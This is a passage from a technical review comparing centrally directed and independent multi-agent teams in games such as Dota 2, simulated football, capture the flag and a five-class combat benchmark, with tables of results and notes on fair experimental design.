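1. They searched for a good team response to each tactic in simulation. Each robot's part is a small controller with several internal states. The current state determines which task the robot is likely to choose, such as patrolling three points, and the robot can move to another state when the task ends.
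2. They linked the controllers, so that a robot can move from a state in one response to a state in another. A second search set the probabilities of these moves.

Unlike in the drone example, the robots don't calculate a probability for each enemy tactic. Each robot follows one response until a link switches it to another. No strategy layer runs during the match, so two teammates may be responding to different tactics.

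The table gives average scores over 1,000 simulated games for three of the team's policies:

| Team's policy | Against all-out defence | Against all-out attack | Against opponents that switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to all-out defence | 481 | 127 | 330 |
| Response to all-out attack | 323 | 375 | 310 |
| Linked policy | 469 | 301 | 387 |

The linked policy scored 17% more than the best single response when opponents switched tactics. When they kept to one tactic, it scored 3% to 20% less than the response designed for that tactic.

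The linked policy had trained against the same switching probabilities used in this test. Hoang and colleagues therefore tried six new sets, and also trained another policy on a range of probabilities. The wider training made little difference, with an average score of 391 compared with 388.

They also give a theoretical guarantee, which concerns the average score over an assumed distribution of switching opponents. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it is meant to limit the shortfall from the best possible linked policy to

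$$2\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon + \ln(16m/\delta)}{2m-1}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $m$ is the number of sample opponents in training, and $\varepsilon$ allows for an imperfect search. Even if the search were perfect, 1,000 sample opponents would leave a possible shortfall of 0.16 at $\delta = 0.05$. The theorem as printed is weaker still. It limits how far the team's score can exceed the best possible score, which is trivially true, so it works as intended only if the score is a loss to be minimised.

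### Why the matching response may be wrong

The response prepared for the opponent's most likely tactic may not be the best choice, even if the strategy layer's probabilities are exactly right. Suppose three tactics have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A specialised response that always beats the first tactic and always loses to the others wins 40% of the time. A cautious response that wins 60% of the time against each tactic is better, although it is not the best response to any of them.

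*Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues, 2026) tests this with two pursuers chasing an evader among buildings. One pursuer flies overhead and sees a large area, while the other has a narrower view but is the only one that can catch the evader. The pursuers share everything they see, so the paper treats them as a single decision-maker that chooses among nine team policies, each trained as the response to a different type of evader. The evader's type stays the same throughout a game, but the pursuers can change policy at every step.

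A selector trained by reinforcement learning to catch evaders scored 11% higher than one trained to identify the evader's type and use the matching policy. It scored 20% higher than a version of the second selector trained to identify evaders only on games in which the pursuers never changed policy. The first selector often chose a policy other than the matching one, and late in a game it chose the matching policy no more often than chance.

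The researchers then told the pursuers the evader's true type partway through the game and had them use the matching policy from then on. The later the pursuers were told, the worse they did, and when told late enough, they did worse than the best selector, which was never given the type. The matching policy had been trained from the normal starting positions, but by then other policies had moved the pursuers elsewhere.

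As with the volleyball skills, practice has to cover these handovers, so a strategy layer should learn from games that include its own switches.

### When the opponents read the plan

The opponents can make the same kind of inference about the team. *CoupVisor* (2026), a paper on a bluffing game, notes that an opponent can work out a deterministic policy and respond to it. The drone team that moves up whenever its belief passes 2/3 is easy to exploit, because its opponents can send their setter towards the net and then attack deep. The team then incurs the switching penalty and wins only 20% of such rallies, compared with 60% if it had stayed back.

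A central plan coordinates teammates by linking their actions, but this link also lets an opponent predict some players' actions from another's. Suppose each of three players goes left or right. If they toss separate coins, an opponent who sees where one goes learns nothing about the other two. But if the strategy layer chooses between "all left" and "all right", an opponent who sees the first player move knows where the other two will go.

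A larger playbook can help if several plans begin in the same way. For example, with three players, the layer could choose with equal probability among four plans: all go left, or any one goes left and the other two go right. An opponent who sees one player's move still has only even odds of guessing either of the others, and must see two players' moves to be certain of the third. This works only if all four plans are good enough to use and the layer's choice stays secret.

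### How far to trust a guess

Randomising protects the team, but it also limits what the team can gain from an opponent's mistakes. Take the earlier example of an attacker that hits left 70% of the time and scores only when the defender covers the wrong side:

| How often the defender covers left | Stops if the attacker keeps hitting left 70% of the time | Stops against the worst possible attacker |
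|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 54% | 40% |
| 80% | 62% | 20% |
| 100% | 70% | 0% |

For every four points the defender hopes to gain, its guarantee falls by ten. The guess could be wrong even if the attacker is not trying to deceive. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) points out that small samples of observations are noisy and that the method used to model the opponent may rest on false assumptions.

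Larger games can offer a better trade-off between exploiting the opponent and being exploitable. A common compromise is the restricted Nash response, which *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes. The player assumes that the opponent follows the guessed strategy with probability $p$ and otherwise plays a best response to the player. Setting $p=0$ gives equilibrium play, and $p=1$ gives a full best response to the guess. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, measured the trade-off in small two-player poker games. Against one opponent with marked weaknesses, $p=0.5$ kept 46% of the possible gain with 6% of the exploitability.

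Their method also checks each new strategy's exploitability, the most that a perfect opponent could win against it, and rejects the strategy if this exceeds a chosen budget. A wrong guess may reduce the gain, but it cannot raise the expected loss above the budget. Against 24 scripted opponents, the method gained 6.2 times as much as a rule that required firm evidence before exploiting a weakness. A simpler method that used the same guesses but mixed equilibrium play with a full best response reached an exploitability of 13.6 times the budget.

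This check would be hard to carry out for large team games, because it needs the opposing team's exact best response.

### Planning for an opponent that knows more

In some games, the opponents know something that the team cannot infer from their behaviour in time. In *Beyond Bayesian Nash*, Aggarwal and How (2026) study capture the flag between three attackers and two defenders on a network of paths. The flag is at the end of one of three corridors. The defenders know which one, but the attackers see the flag only when they get close. The attackers initially estimate the probabilities as 10% for the left corridor, 55% for the middle and 35% for the right.

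Bayesian planning maximises the average payoff under these probabilities. This is risky if the defenders can influence where the flag goes, because they could choose a place that the plan neglects. Aggarwal and How instead minimise regret, which here means the payoff lost by not knowing the flag's location $\theta$. If $V(\pi,\theta)$ is the attackers' expected payoff from policy $\pi$ against given defenders, the regret is

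$$R(\pi,\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi',\theta) - V(\pi,\theta).$$

A simplified example with two locations shows how this differs from other goals. The entries are chances of capturing the flag:

| Plan | Flag on the left | Flag on the right | Average if left is 80% likely | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All go left | 0.9 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.4 |
| All go right | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.7 |
| Split up | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.3 |

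Under Bayesian planning, everyone goes left. A team that wants the best worst-case payoff sends everyone right, because it then has at least a 0.2 chance wherever the flag is. This does much worse when the flag is on the left, and only slightly better in a location that is difficult anyway. If the team must choose one plan and wants to minimise its largest regret, it splits up.

Aggarwal and How do not discard the estimated probabilities completely. Their objective is

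$$\min_\pi \max_{\mu \in S} \sum_\theta \mu(\theta) R(\pi,\theta),$$

where $S$ is a set of possible probability distributions. Locations that were unlikely must stay unlikely, but the rest of the probability can move freely. In the experiment, the left corridor can have at most 15%, while the right or the middle can have anything up to 100%.

During training, the method repeatedly finds the distribution in $S$ that causes the most regret, trains the attackers against it and saves the result. The final strategy is a mixture of saved and handwritten team policies. The researchers trained it 24 times against each of three fixed defending strategies and compared it with three alternatives:

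| Alternative | Worst-case regret of the new method | Average payoff of the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian planning | 0.15 to 0.18 lower | No clear difference |
| Minimising regret without using the probabilities | 0.04 to 0.63 lower | 0.03 to 0.35 higher |
| Maximising the worst-case payoff over $S$ | No clear difference | 0.03 to 0.05 higher |

A capture is worth 1 and a failure −1, so the improvement over Bayesian planning is seven to nine percentage points in the chance of capture. The improvement was inconsistent: across 24 runs against each of the three defences, the new method had lower regret in 17, 14 and 13. The Bayesian team used a single trained policy while the new method used a mixture, which may explain part of the difference.

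In the other two rows, the smallest differences are inconclusive. The researchers then designed a second map to separate regret from worst-case payoff. Against the one defence tested there, their method had 0.07 less regret and a slightly higher average payoff than the method that maximises the worst-case payoff, but a lower worst-case payoff. The defenders could not learn new tactics in response in any of these tests, so the tests measure robustness to the flag's location more than robustness to an adapting team.

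### Strategies written and rewritten as code

A team can also prepare for new tactics by improving its strategy against a growing set of opponents before the match. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, did this for a three-a-side capture-the-flag contest at sea. Their early players, trained by reinforcement learning, could not outperform handwritten programs, so they had a language model rewrite the programs instead. Their system, FAMOU, starts with four handwritten strategies and repeats these steps:

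1. It selects a program that has scored well or that it has rarely tried to improve.
2. The language model receives the program, the rules and the results against each opponent. It writes a complete new version, typically 500 to 1,700 lines long.
3. The new version plays three games against every opponent in the pool.
4. The most promising versions play 20 games against each opponent. A new champion joins the pool, so later versions have to beat it too.
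5. If progress stalls, the opponent that gives the champion the most trouble counts double in the scoring. With five equally weighted opponents, its weight rises from 20% to 40%, and the others fall to 15% each.

The longer tests matter because three games are too few to measure performance reliably. In early experiments, scores from three games had a rank correlation of only 0.11 with scores from 20 to 40 games.

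Li and colleagues compared FAMOU with two other systems that use language models to improve code, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. Both kept the same test opponents throughout. All three systems began with the same programs and ran for 400 rounds. The finished strategies then played five familiar opponents and five that no system had used in training. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the language model, the win rates were:

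| System | Opponents during development | Against familiar opponents | Against new opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAMOU | Growing pool | 74% | 62% |
| ShinkaEvolve | Fixed pool | 78% | 34% |
| OpenEvolve | Fixed pool | 69% | 31% |

ShinkaEvolve's strategies had adapted to the particular teams they faced in development, and their win rate fell by more than half against new ones. ShinkaEvolve would look best if judged only by its results against the familiar opponents.

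The growing pool is a plausible reason for FAMOU's advantage, but the systems also differ in other ways, and FAMOU played more test games. When the researchers removed only the growing pool, a score combining win rate and winning margin fell from 0.521 to 0.450. They ran this test once, with Gemini-2.5-Flash, and the drop is smaller than the full system's standard deviation of 0.108 across three runs with the same model. Removing the longer tests caused a larger drop, to 0.385.

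The language model added tactics that the original programs lacked. In one, a player looks 1.5 seconds ahead along each of 23 possible headings before choosing a move. Another stops players from swapping roles when they are deep in enemy territory. Each player's code can read every player's position, so teammates can work out the same roles without messages, much as they would with a locker-room agreement.

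A strategy developed by FAMOU came first in the physical-robot round-robin of the 2026 contest and third in simulation. The language model runs before the match, so the program can react only in ways already in its code. An opponent that plays against it often enough could learn to predict it.

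## Comparing centrally directed teams with independent teammates

Some strong teams, such as Li and colleagues' capture-the-flag players, have no strategy layer running during the match. In OpenAI Five and TiZero, two well-known learned teams, every player also chooses its own actions. These two teams are the main evidence that a team can do without a strategy layer.

### Five copies of one network

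*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. In the game, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. Five copies of one neural network each controlled one hero, acting 7.5 times a second, or about 20,000 times in a 45-minute game. Because teammates in Dota 2 share their vision, all five copies received nearly the same 16,000 numbers, along with a label for the hero they controlled. Each copy had its own memory and chose its own action.

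During training, a setting called team spirit, $\tau$, mixed each player's own reward $r_i$ with the team's average reward $\bar r$:

$$r_i' = (1-\tau)\,r_i + \tau\,\bar r.$$

Suppose one player earns 1 for a kill and its four teammates earn nothing. At $\tau = 0$ the player keeps the whole reward, at $\tau = 0.5$ it receives 0.6 and each teammate 0.1, and at $\tau = 1$ all five receive 0.2. The total is always 1, so $\tau$ changes only each player's share.

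A low $\tau$ makes it easier for a player to learn which of its own actions worked, but it discourages sacrifice. If a player gives up 1 point so that a teammate can gain 3, the team's average reward is 0.4 and the player receives

$$-(1-\tau) + 0.4\,\tau = 1.4\,\tau - 1.$$

This is positive only when $\tau$ is above about 0.71. The system also subtracted the opposing team's reward, because the game is zero-sum.

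In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. Excluding the 3,140 games that people abandoned, which counted as wins for OpenAI Five, its win rate was 99.0%. The game was slightly simplified, with 17 of the 117 heroes available, and handwritten rules decided which items to buy.

OpenAI wrote in 2018 that researchers generally expected such long games to need new methods, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning. After the match against OG, OpenAI reported that it had mainly needed more scale. The 2019 version was trained with eight times as much compute as the version that lost to professionals in 2018, and beat it 99.9% of the time.

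The result from Berner and colleagues shows that players acting separately can reach the highest level when they share nearly all their information. All five copies had the same network and almost the same input, so each had most of what it needed to predict its teammates. The result is weaker evidence about teams with private views, such as drones that each see the ball from a different angle. Berner and colleagues also did not train a version with a strategy layer, which might have needed less than ten months of training.

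### Football without a captain

In *TiZero*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2023) trained ten outfield players for simulated 11-a-side football, with a rule-based goalkeeper and no recordings of human or expert play. Goals are too rare in full matches to teach beginners much, so the players first went through a curriculum of ten levels. At the lowest level, the opponents were weak and play began close to the opponents' goal. Once the team did well enough, it moved to a level with a harder starting position and stronger opponents, which were copies of the players from the level below.

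After the last level, the team trained by self-play in two alternating steps. It first played its latest saved version in 80% of games and older versions in the rest. It then faced the whole pool of saved opponents, and met opponent $j$ with a probability proportional to

$$(1-p_j)^2,$$

where $p_j$ is the chance of beating that opponent. If the team beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, it meets them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of these games.

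TiZero trains its ten players centrally but runs them separately, and all ten share one policy network that also receives the player's number. The usual multi-agent version of PPO limits how much an update can change each player's policy, while Lin and colleagues apply the limit to the team's joint action. If an update makes each player's chosen action 5% more likely, the joint action becomes $1.05^{10} \approx 1.63$ times as likely. A 20% limit on the joint action would prevent this change, even though it falls within a 20% limit for each player. In smaller cooperative games, the joint limit did as well as or better than the usual method.

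TiZero won 85.0% of its test matches and lost 6.5%. TiKick, the best earlier system for controlling the whole team, won 54.3%. TiZero also averaged 19.2 passes and 1.3 assists per match, compared with TiKick's 7.0 and 0.6. These figures suggest teamwork, but the training reward included 0.05 for successful passes, which may explain some of the passing. The simulator's built-in team passed more than TiKick, at 11.5 passes per match, but won only 15.6% of the time.

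Training took 45 days on 800 processors and two graphics cards. Later teams also did well without central orders, including Su and colleagues' four-legged robots and a football team that was trained with fictitious cross-play and won most of its matches against TiKick.

### A cheaper test with five classes

Few research groups can afford to train a Dota 2 team twice, with and without a strategy layer, to see what the layer adds. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann and Ramamoorthy, 2026) introduces a game that is much cheaper to train on but still depends on teamwork. Two teams of five fight on a small map with obstacles. A kill earns one point, or two if the victim is near its own starting edge, and the first team to reach 20 points wins. If neither does within 300 steps (ticks), the game is a draw.

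Each team has one player from each of five classes. Every class has a basic ability, a permanent effect and a major ability that takes 30 ticks to recharge:

| Class | Strength | Major ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mage | Highest basic damage, but lowest health | Burst: deals 50% more damage for five ticks |
| Warrior | Most health | Charge: rushes at an enemy, stuns it for one tick and slows it for five |
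| Hunter | Sees and shoots furthest | Trap: stuns an enemy for four ticks, unless damage frees it sooner |
| Rogue | Moves fastest | Poison: hits hard, slows the target and halves its healing |
| Priest | Only healer, but cannot cause damage | Salvation: restores a teammate to full health |

A team can gain a lot by combining these abilities. For example, the Warrior can charge an enemy and slow it just before the Mage uses Burst. Each player sees what its teammates see, as well as the last actions of the players in view.

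The researchers trained six teams for about 250 million game steps each, against similar mixtures of versions of themselves, earlier models and scripted opponents. Training took between 3.6 and 6.9 hours on one graphics card. These six teams and three scripted ones then played 200 games per pairing on maps that none had trained on.

All the learned teams ranked above the scripted ones. Recurrent IPPO, a form of PPO in which players have a memory and the critic learns from each player's own observations, finished first, ahead of the two teams trained with a central critic. But it beat its closest equivalent, recurrent MAPPO, by an average of only 0.6 points per game. Each method had one finished training run in the ranking, so chance differences between runs could explain such a small lead.

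### One person in charge of all five players

An expert human then controlled all five players on one team in three games against recurrent IPPO, winning 21–4, 20–8 and 21–1. In 960 games on the same maps, no other entrant had beaten recurrent IPPO by more than 14 points. The expert saw only what the five players could see, so the result did not come from a better view of the game.

Hawili and colleagues compared how the two sides used their abilities:

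| Measure | Expert | Recurrent IPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Major abilities used within four ticks of a teammate's | 89% (56 of 63) | 57% (38 of 67) |
| Major abilities used on the first possible tick | 25% | 51% |
| Bursts used with an enemy in reach | 14 of 15 | 0 of 16 |
| Bursts used within four ticks of a Charge | 15 of 15 | 3 of 16 |
| Badly hurt teammates healed within two ticks | 74% | 49% |

Two players who use their abilities often will sometimes use them together by accident. To estimate how often, the researchers shifted each player's abilities by a random number of ticks and counted how many fell within four ticks of a teammate's, repeating this 2,000 times for each side. By chance alone, about 60% did. None of the random shifts reached the expert's 89%. The learned team's timing was no better coordinated than chance, since 77% of the shifts matched or exceeded its 57%.

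Hawili and colleagues suggest that this happened because the learned team has to coordinate five separate decisions, while the expert makes one decision for all five players. The team theory described earlier makes this plausible. If five players each toss a coin to choose between two equally good moments to attack, they all choose the same moment only one time in 16.

Some of the mistakes had little to do with teamwork, though. The Mage used all 16 Bursts with no enemy in reach, which a player could learn to avoid on its own. The team could also have learned to coordinate without central orders. If the Mage can see the Warrior, it can see a Charge on the next tick and respond while the target is still slow. Recurrent IPPO was still improving when its training ended, and OpenAI Five's record suggests that separate players can improve a lot with more training.

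The match was also a limited test. It had only three games, and the expert had designed the game and had over 20 years of experience with similar ones. The expert could think for as long as they liked before each move, and a full game took about an hour. Within the tournament, attacking together did not predict success either, as the number of ticks in which at least two teammates caused damage had almost no correlation with a team's rating.

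The expert's results therefore suggest that making decisions jointly helps, but they do not measure the value of a strategy layer. The expert had full central control, choosing every action on every tick. The researchers did not test a layer that sent orders every ten ticks, which might have missed some of the best moments to attack.

### Playing with unfamiliar teammates

Players who train only with copies of themselves can develop habits that other players do not share. To measure this, Hawili and colleagues replaced one of recurrent IPPO's players with the player of the same class from another learned team, testing all five classes with each of the five other methods. In 24 of the 25 cases, the team's average result worsened by 0.8 to 7.2 points per game. With four of the replacements, recurrent IPPO, which had won the tournament, lost more games than it won.

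The newcomers that stood furthest from their teammates tended to hurt the team most, because healing and several other benefits work only at close range. The other four players hardly adjusted, staying on average within 0.12 map units of their usual distances on a map 20 units long. A strong player was not always a good replacement. The players from PQN-VDN, which came second in the tournament, were among the worst fits.

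The expert also played the Mage alongside four recurrent IPPO players. This mixed team won two of its three games against PQN-VDN, with results in recurrent IPPO's normal range. But the expert gave the partnership the lowest possible ratings for fluency, trust and predictability, and reported having to adapt to teammates who did not adapt in return. A team can therefore get normal results despite poor cooperation if one person does all the adapting.

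In 2019, OpenAI described a better experience for people who played alongside OpenAI Five. These people reported feeling supported, even though OpenAI Five's players had trained only with copies of themselves. The two results are hard to reconcile because OpenAI did not compare scores with and without a human teammate. OpenAI Five's much longer training may have prepared its players for more situations.

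A strategy layer could help such a team by telling the newcomer where to stand and the others how to make room. The newcomer would still need to understand the orders and have the skills to carry them out. Liu and colleagues designed their coach for teams whose members change, but it worked with players that had trained to follow its messages.

### Positions that require a plan

Hawili and colleagues also designed eight endgames in which a team is close to losing but can still win within five to ten ticks. In one, the team trails 17–19 with five ticks left and needs three kills:

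1. The Hunter traps the enemy Rogue and then stops shooting, because any damage would free it.
2. The Priest, with one health point left, keeps healing the Hunter, which acts as bait for the enemy Warrior.
3. The Mage uses Burst at once and kills the enemy Mage and the trapped Rogue.
4. When the enemy Warrior charges at the Hunter, the Mage kills it too.

None of the nine teams solved any of the eight endgames. Together, they won 23 of 18,432 attempts, and none won any endgame significantly more often than a team that acted at random. In five of the endgames, almost every loss came within two ticks, when the enemy killed a weak teammate.

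This shows a weakness in all the entrants, but the lack of a central decision-maker may not be the cause. The learned players choose actions directly instead of simulating what will happen next, and they had not trained on these positions. A central layer trained in the same way might fail too. A program that searched the team's possible moves might find the solution, because each endgame is short and the game has no random events.

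The researchers also tested a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, by prompting it separately for every player on every tick. It lost 77 of its 90 games and drew the other 13. Although 99.97% of its answers were legal, about 95% of the legal ones did not include an attack. At least two of its players caused damage together in only 1.1 ticks per game, compared with 45.7 for its opponents.

The model had no memory of earlier ticks and could not reason before answering. Hawili and colleagues did not test larger reasoning models, so the result is weak evidence of what those could do. It is also weak evidence about central strategy, because no model ever chose orders for the whole team, and a model that rarely attacks would lose even with perfect coordination.

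### Testing strategy instead of aim

In many combat benchmarks, a team can win through better movement and aim alone. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed *HLSMAC* to avoid this, with 12 StarCraft II scenarios based on the Thirty-Six Stratagems, a collection of Chinese military sayings. In "Besiege Wei to Rescue Zhao", a large enemy force attacks the team's main building while the team's seven soldiers are too far away to defend it. If the soldiers approach the enemy's base instead, the enemy turns back to protect it. The faster enemy units arrive first, so the soldiers can fight them a few at a time.

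Hong and colleagues tested 21 learning methods, most of which use central training. Nearly 80% of the method-scenario combinations produced no wins, and in four scenarios no method won a game. In "Besiege Wei", one method won every game and another won 78%, while the other 19 won at most 1%. Separate players can therefore carry out this plan, but most of the methods failed to learn it. The researchers used each method's default settings, so some methods might have done better with tuning.

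Winning also did not prove that a team had learned the intended strategy. One method won 93% of games in a scenario about a hidden attack, but recordings showed that it used a different approach. In another scenario, human experts raised a barrier once and lowered it once to trap the enemy, while the learned teams usually raised and lowered it hundreds of times without a clear purpose.

The study also included language-model teams in which a main agent coordinated several others, making them closer to a centrally directed team. These teams failed in every scenario, but they used GPT-3.5, which is far behind current models, so their failure is weak evidence against language models as strategists.

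### When central training helps

Central information can help in training even if every player later acts alone, but two studies from 2026 show that it does not always help. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif and Atif, 2026) compares central and independent learning with two predators chasing two prey on a grid. An independent learner stores a value for each of its own five actions, while a central learner stores one for each of the team's 25 joint actions.

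The central learners did worse as both predators and prey. The predators took up to 18 steps longer to make two captures, and opponents caught the prey up to 24 steps sooner. Part of the problem was that each player still chose its own action, by averaging over everything its partner might do. Suppose the joint values are as follows:

| | Partner flanks | Partner chases |
|---|---|---|
| Player flanks | 10 | 0 |
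| Player chases | 6 | 6 |

Flanking is worth 5 on average and chasing is worth 6, so the player chases. A single decision-maker choosing for both players would pick the joint action worth 10. Knowing the value of joint actions is of limited use when the players choose separately.

Atif and Atif tested this by letting the central learner choose the best joint action. On the small grid, with faster prey and unlimited stamina, this cut the average capture time by 42%, from 40.8 steps to 23.7. It brought no clear improvement elsewhere, and on the larger grid the predators took 6% to 15% longer to catch the prey. In 80% to 94% of the situations they met on that grid, they had never tried the joint action with the highest value in their table. The values started at zero and most rewards were negative, so untried actions looked better than familiar ones.

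Choosing jointly for the team helps only if the strategy layer has learned which joint choices work. Giving orders at the level of skills makes this easier to learn because there are fewer combinations to try. The study used simple tables instead of neural networks, and its task did not require much teamwork because one predator could catch prey alone.

Central training can also teach players to rely on information that they will not have in a match. Saleh Abadi, Eck and Soh (2026), in *TANDEM*, address this with one critic that makes two estimates of whether a player's action was better than expected. The estimate $A_G$ uses the full state, while $A_L$ uses only what the player can see. Training combines them as

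$$A = \chi A_G + (1-\chi) A_L.$$

If the estimates agree on whether the action was good or bad, $\chi$ is 0 and the player learns from its local view. If they disagree, $\chi$ rises and the central estimate has more influence. For example, a firefighter may leave a fire to a teammate without knowing that the teammate has run out of suppressant. The local estimate may rate this decision as good, but the central estimate can correct it.

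With equal training budgets and tuning, TANDEM had the best average score in eight of nine cooperative settings. In one search task, it scored 3.70 and the next-best method, MAPPO, scored 2.63, but a version of TANDEM that never used the central estimate to update the players scored 3.81. Switching between estimates made a statistically significant difference in only one setting, a wildfire task, where it raised the score from 272.6 to 290.1. Most of TANDEM's lead over MAPPO must therefore have come from other parts of the design. The researchers trained with one random seed, and the tasks had no opposing team.

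### What a fair comparison must hold equal

A fair test of central direction should change who makes the decisions and as little else as possible. Both teams need the same information, which was not the case for the language model's team and the players without separate skills in King of the Hill. MARL-BattleGrounds suits this test because teammates already share what they see, so a strategy layer could receive exactly that shared view.

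A test of central direction should also give both teams the same frozen skills, with each independent player learning on its own to choose among them. Otherwise the result may reflect the skills more than the strategy, as may be the case with the drone volleyball team's wins over teams without separate skills.

Training budgets need to include the training used to learn those skills. The MARL-BattleGrounds tournament allows at most 255 million game steps and eight hours on one graphics card. If an entrant builds on one of the benchmark's released models, the steps used to train it count towards the limit. Without such a rule, a strategy layer could appear to learn quickly because most of the training happened earlier.

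Centrally directed and independent teams should face the same opponents, including some that neither has met in training. Self-play alone can be misleading. In Atif and Atif's study, for example, a short capture time could mean that the predators were good or that the prey were bad. Testing both kinds of predator against the same prey removes this ambiguity. To test whether a plan is hard to exploit, researchers also need to train new opponents against each finished team, putting equal effort into each.

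Small programming choices, such as how a learner breaks ties between equally valued actions, can matter as much as the method. The usual version of Atif and Atif's independent learner chose the first tied action in the list, while the central learner chose at random. With this difference, independent self-play had shorter capture times in five of six settings on the larger grid. When both learners broke ties at random, central self-play had shorter times in five of the six. Testing against random opponents did not reveal the problem, because both learners won easily.

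Communication rules also need to match the question being studied. In the MARL-BattleGrounds tournament, players may send messages, but they arrive one tick late, and every player decides alone within a tick. Under these rules, a captain could call for an attack on the next tick but could not control all five players at once the way the expert did.

A direct experiment could use three versions of the same team, all with the same skills and shared view:

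- Players choose their skills separately and draw their own random numbers.
- Players choose separately but share a secret random seed.
- A strategy layer chooses all five skills together every few ticks.

Comparing the first two versions would show how much a shared signal helps. Comparing the last two would show whether a central decision-maker learns better joint choices than separate players who already have that signal.

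The experiment would need many games and several training runs. If two teams are equally good, a 200-game match has a 95% margin of error of about seven percentage points, and 1,000 games reduce this to about three. More games cannot correct for an unusually good or bad training run. The volleyball team's gain from joint training varied by about eight points between runs, so a difference of a few points from one run per method would not show which method is better.
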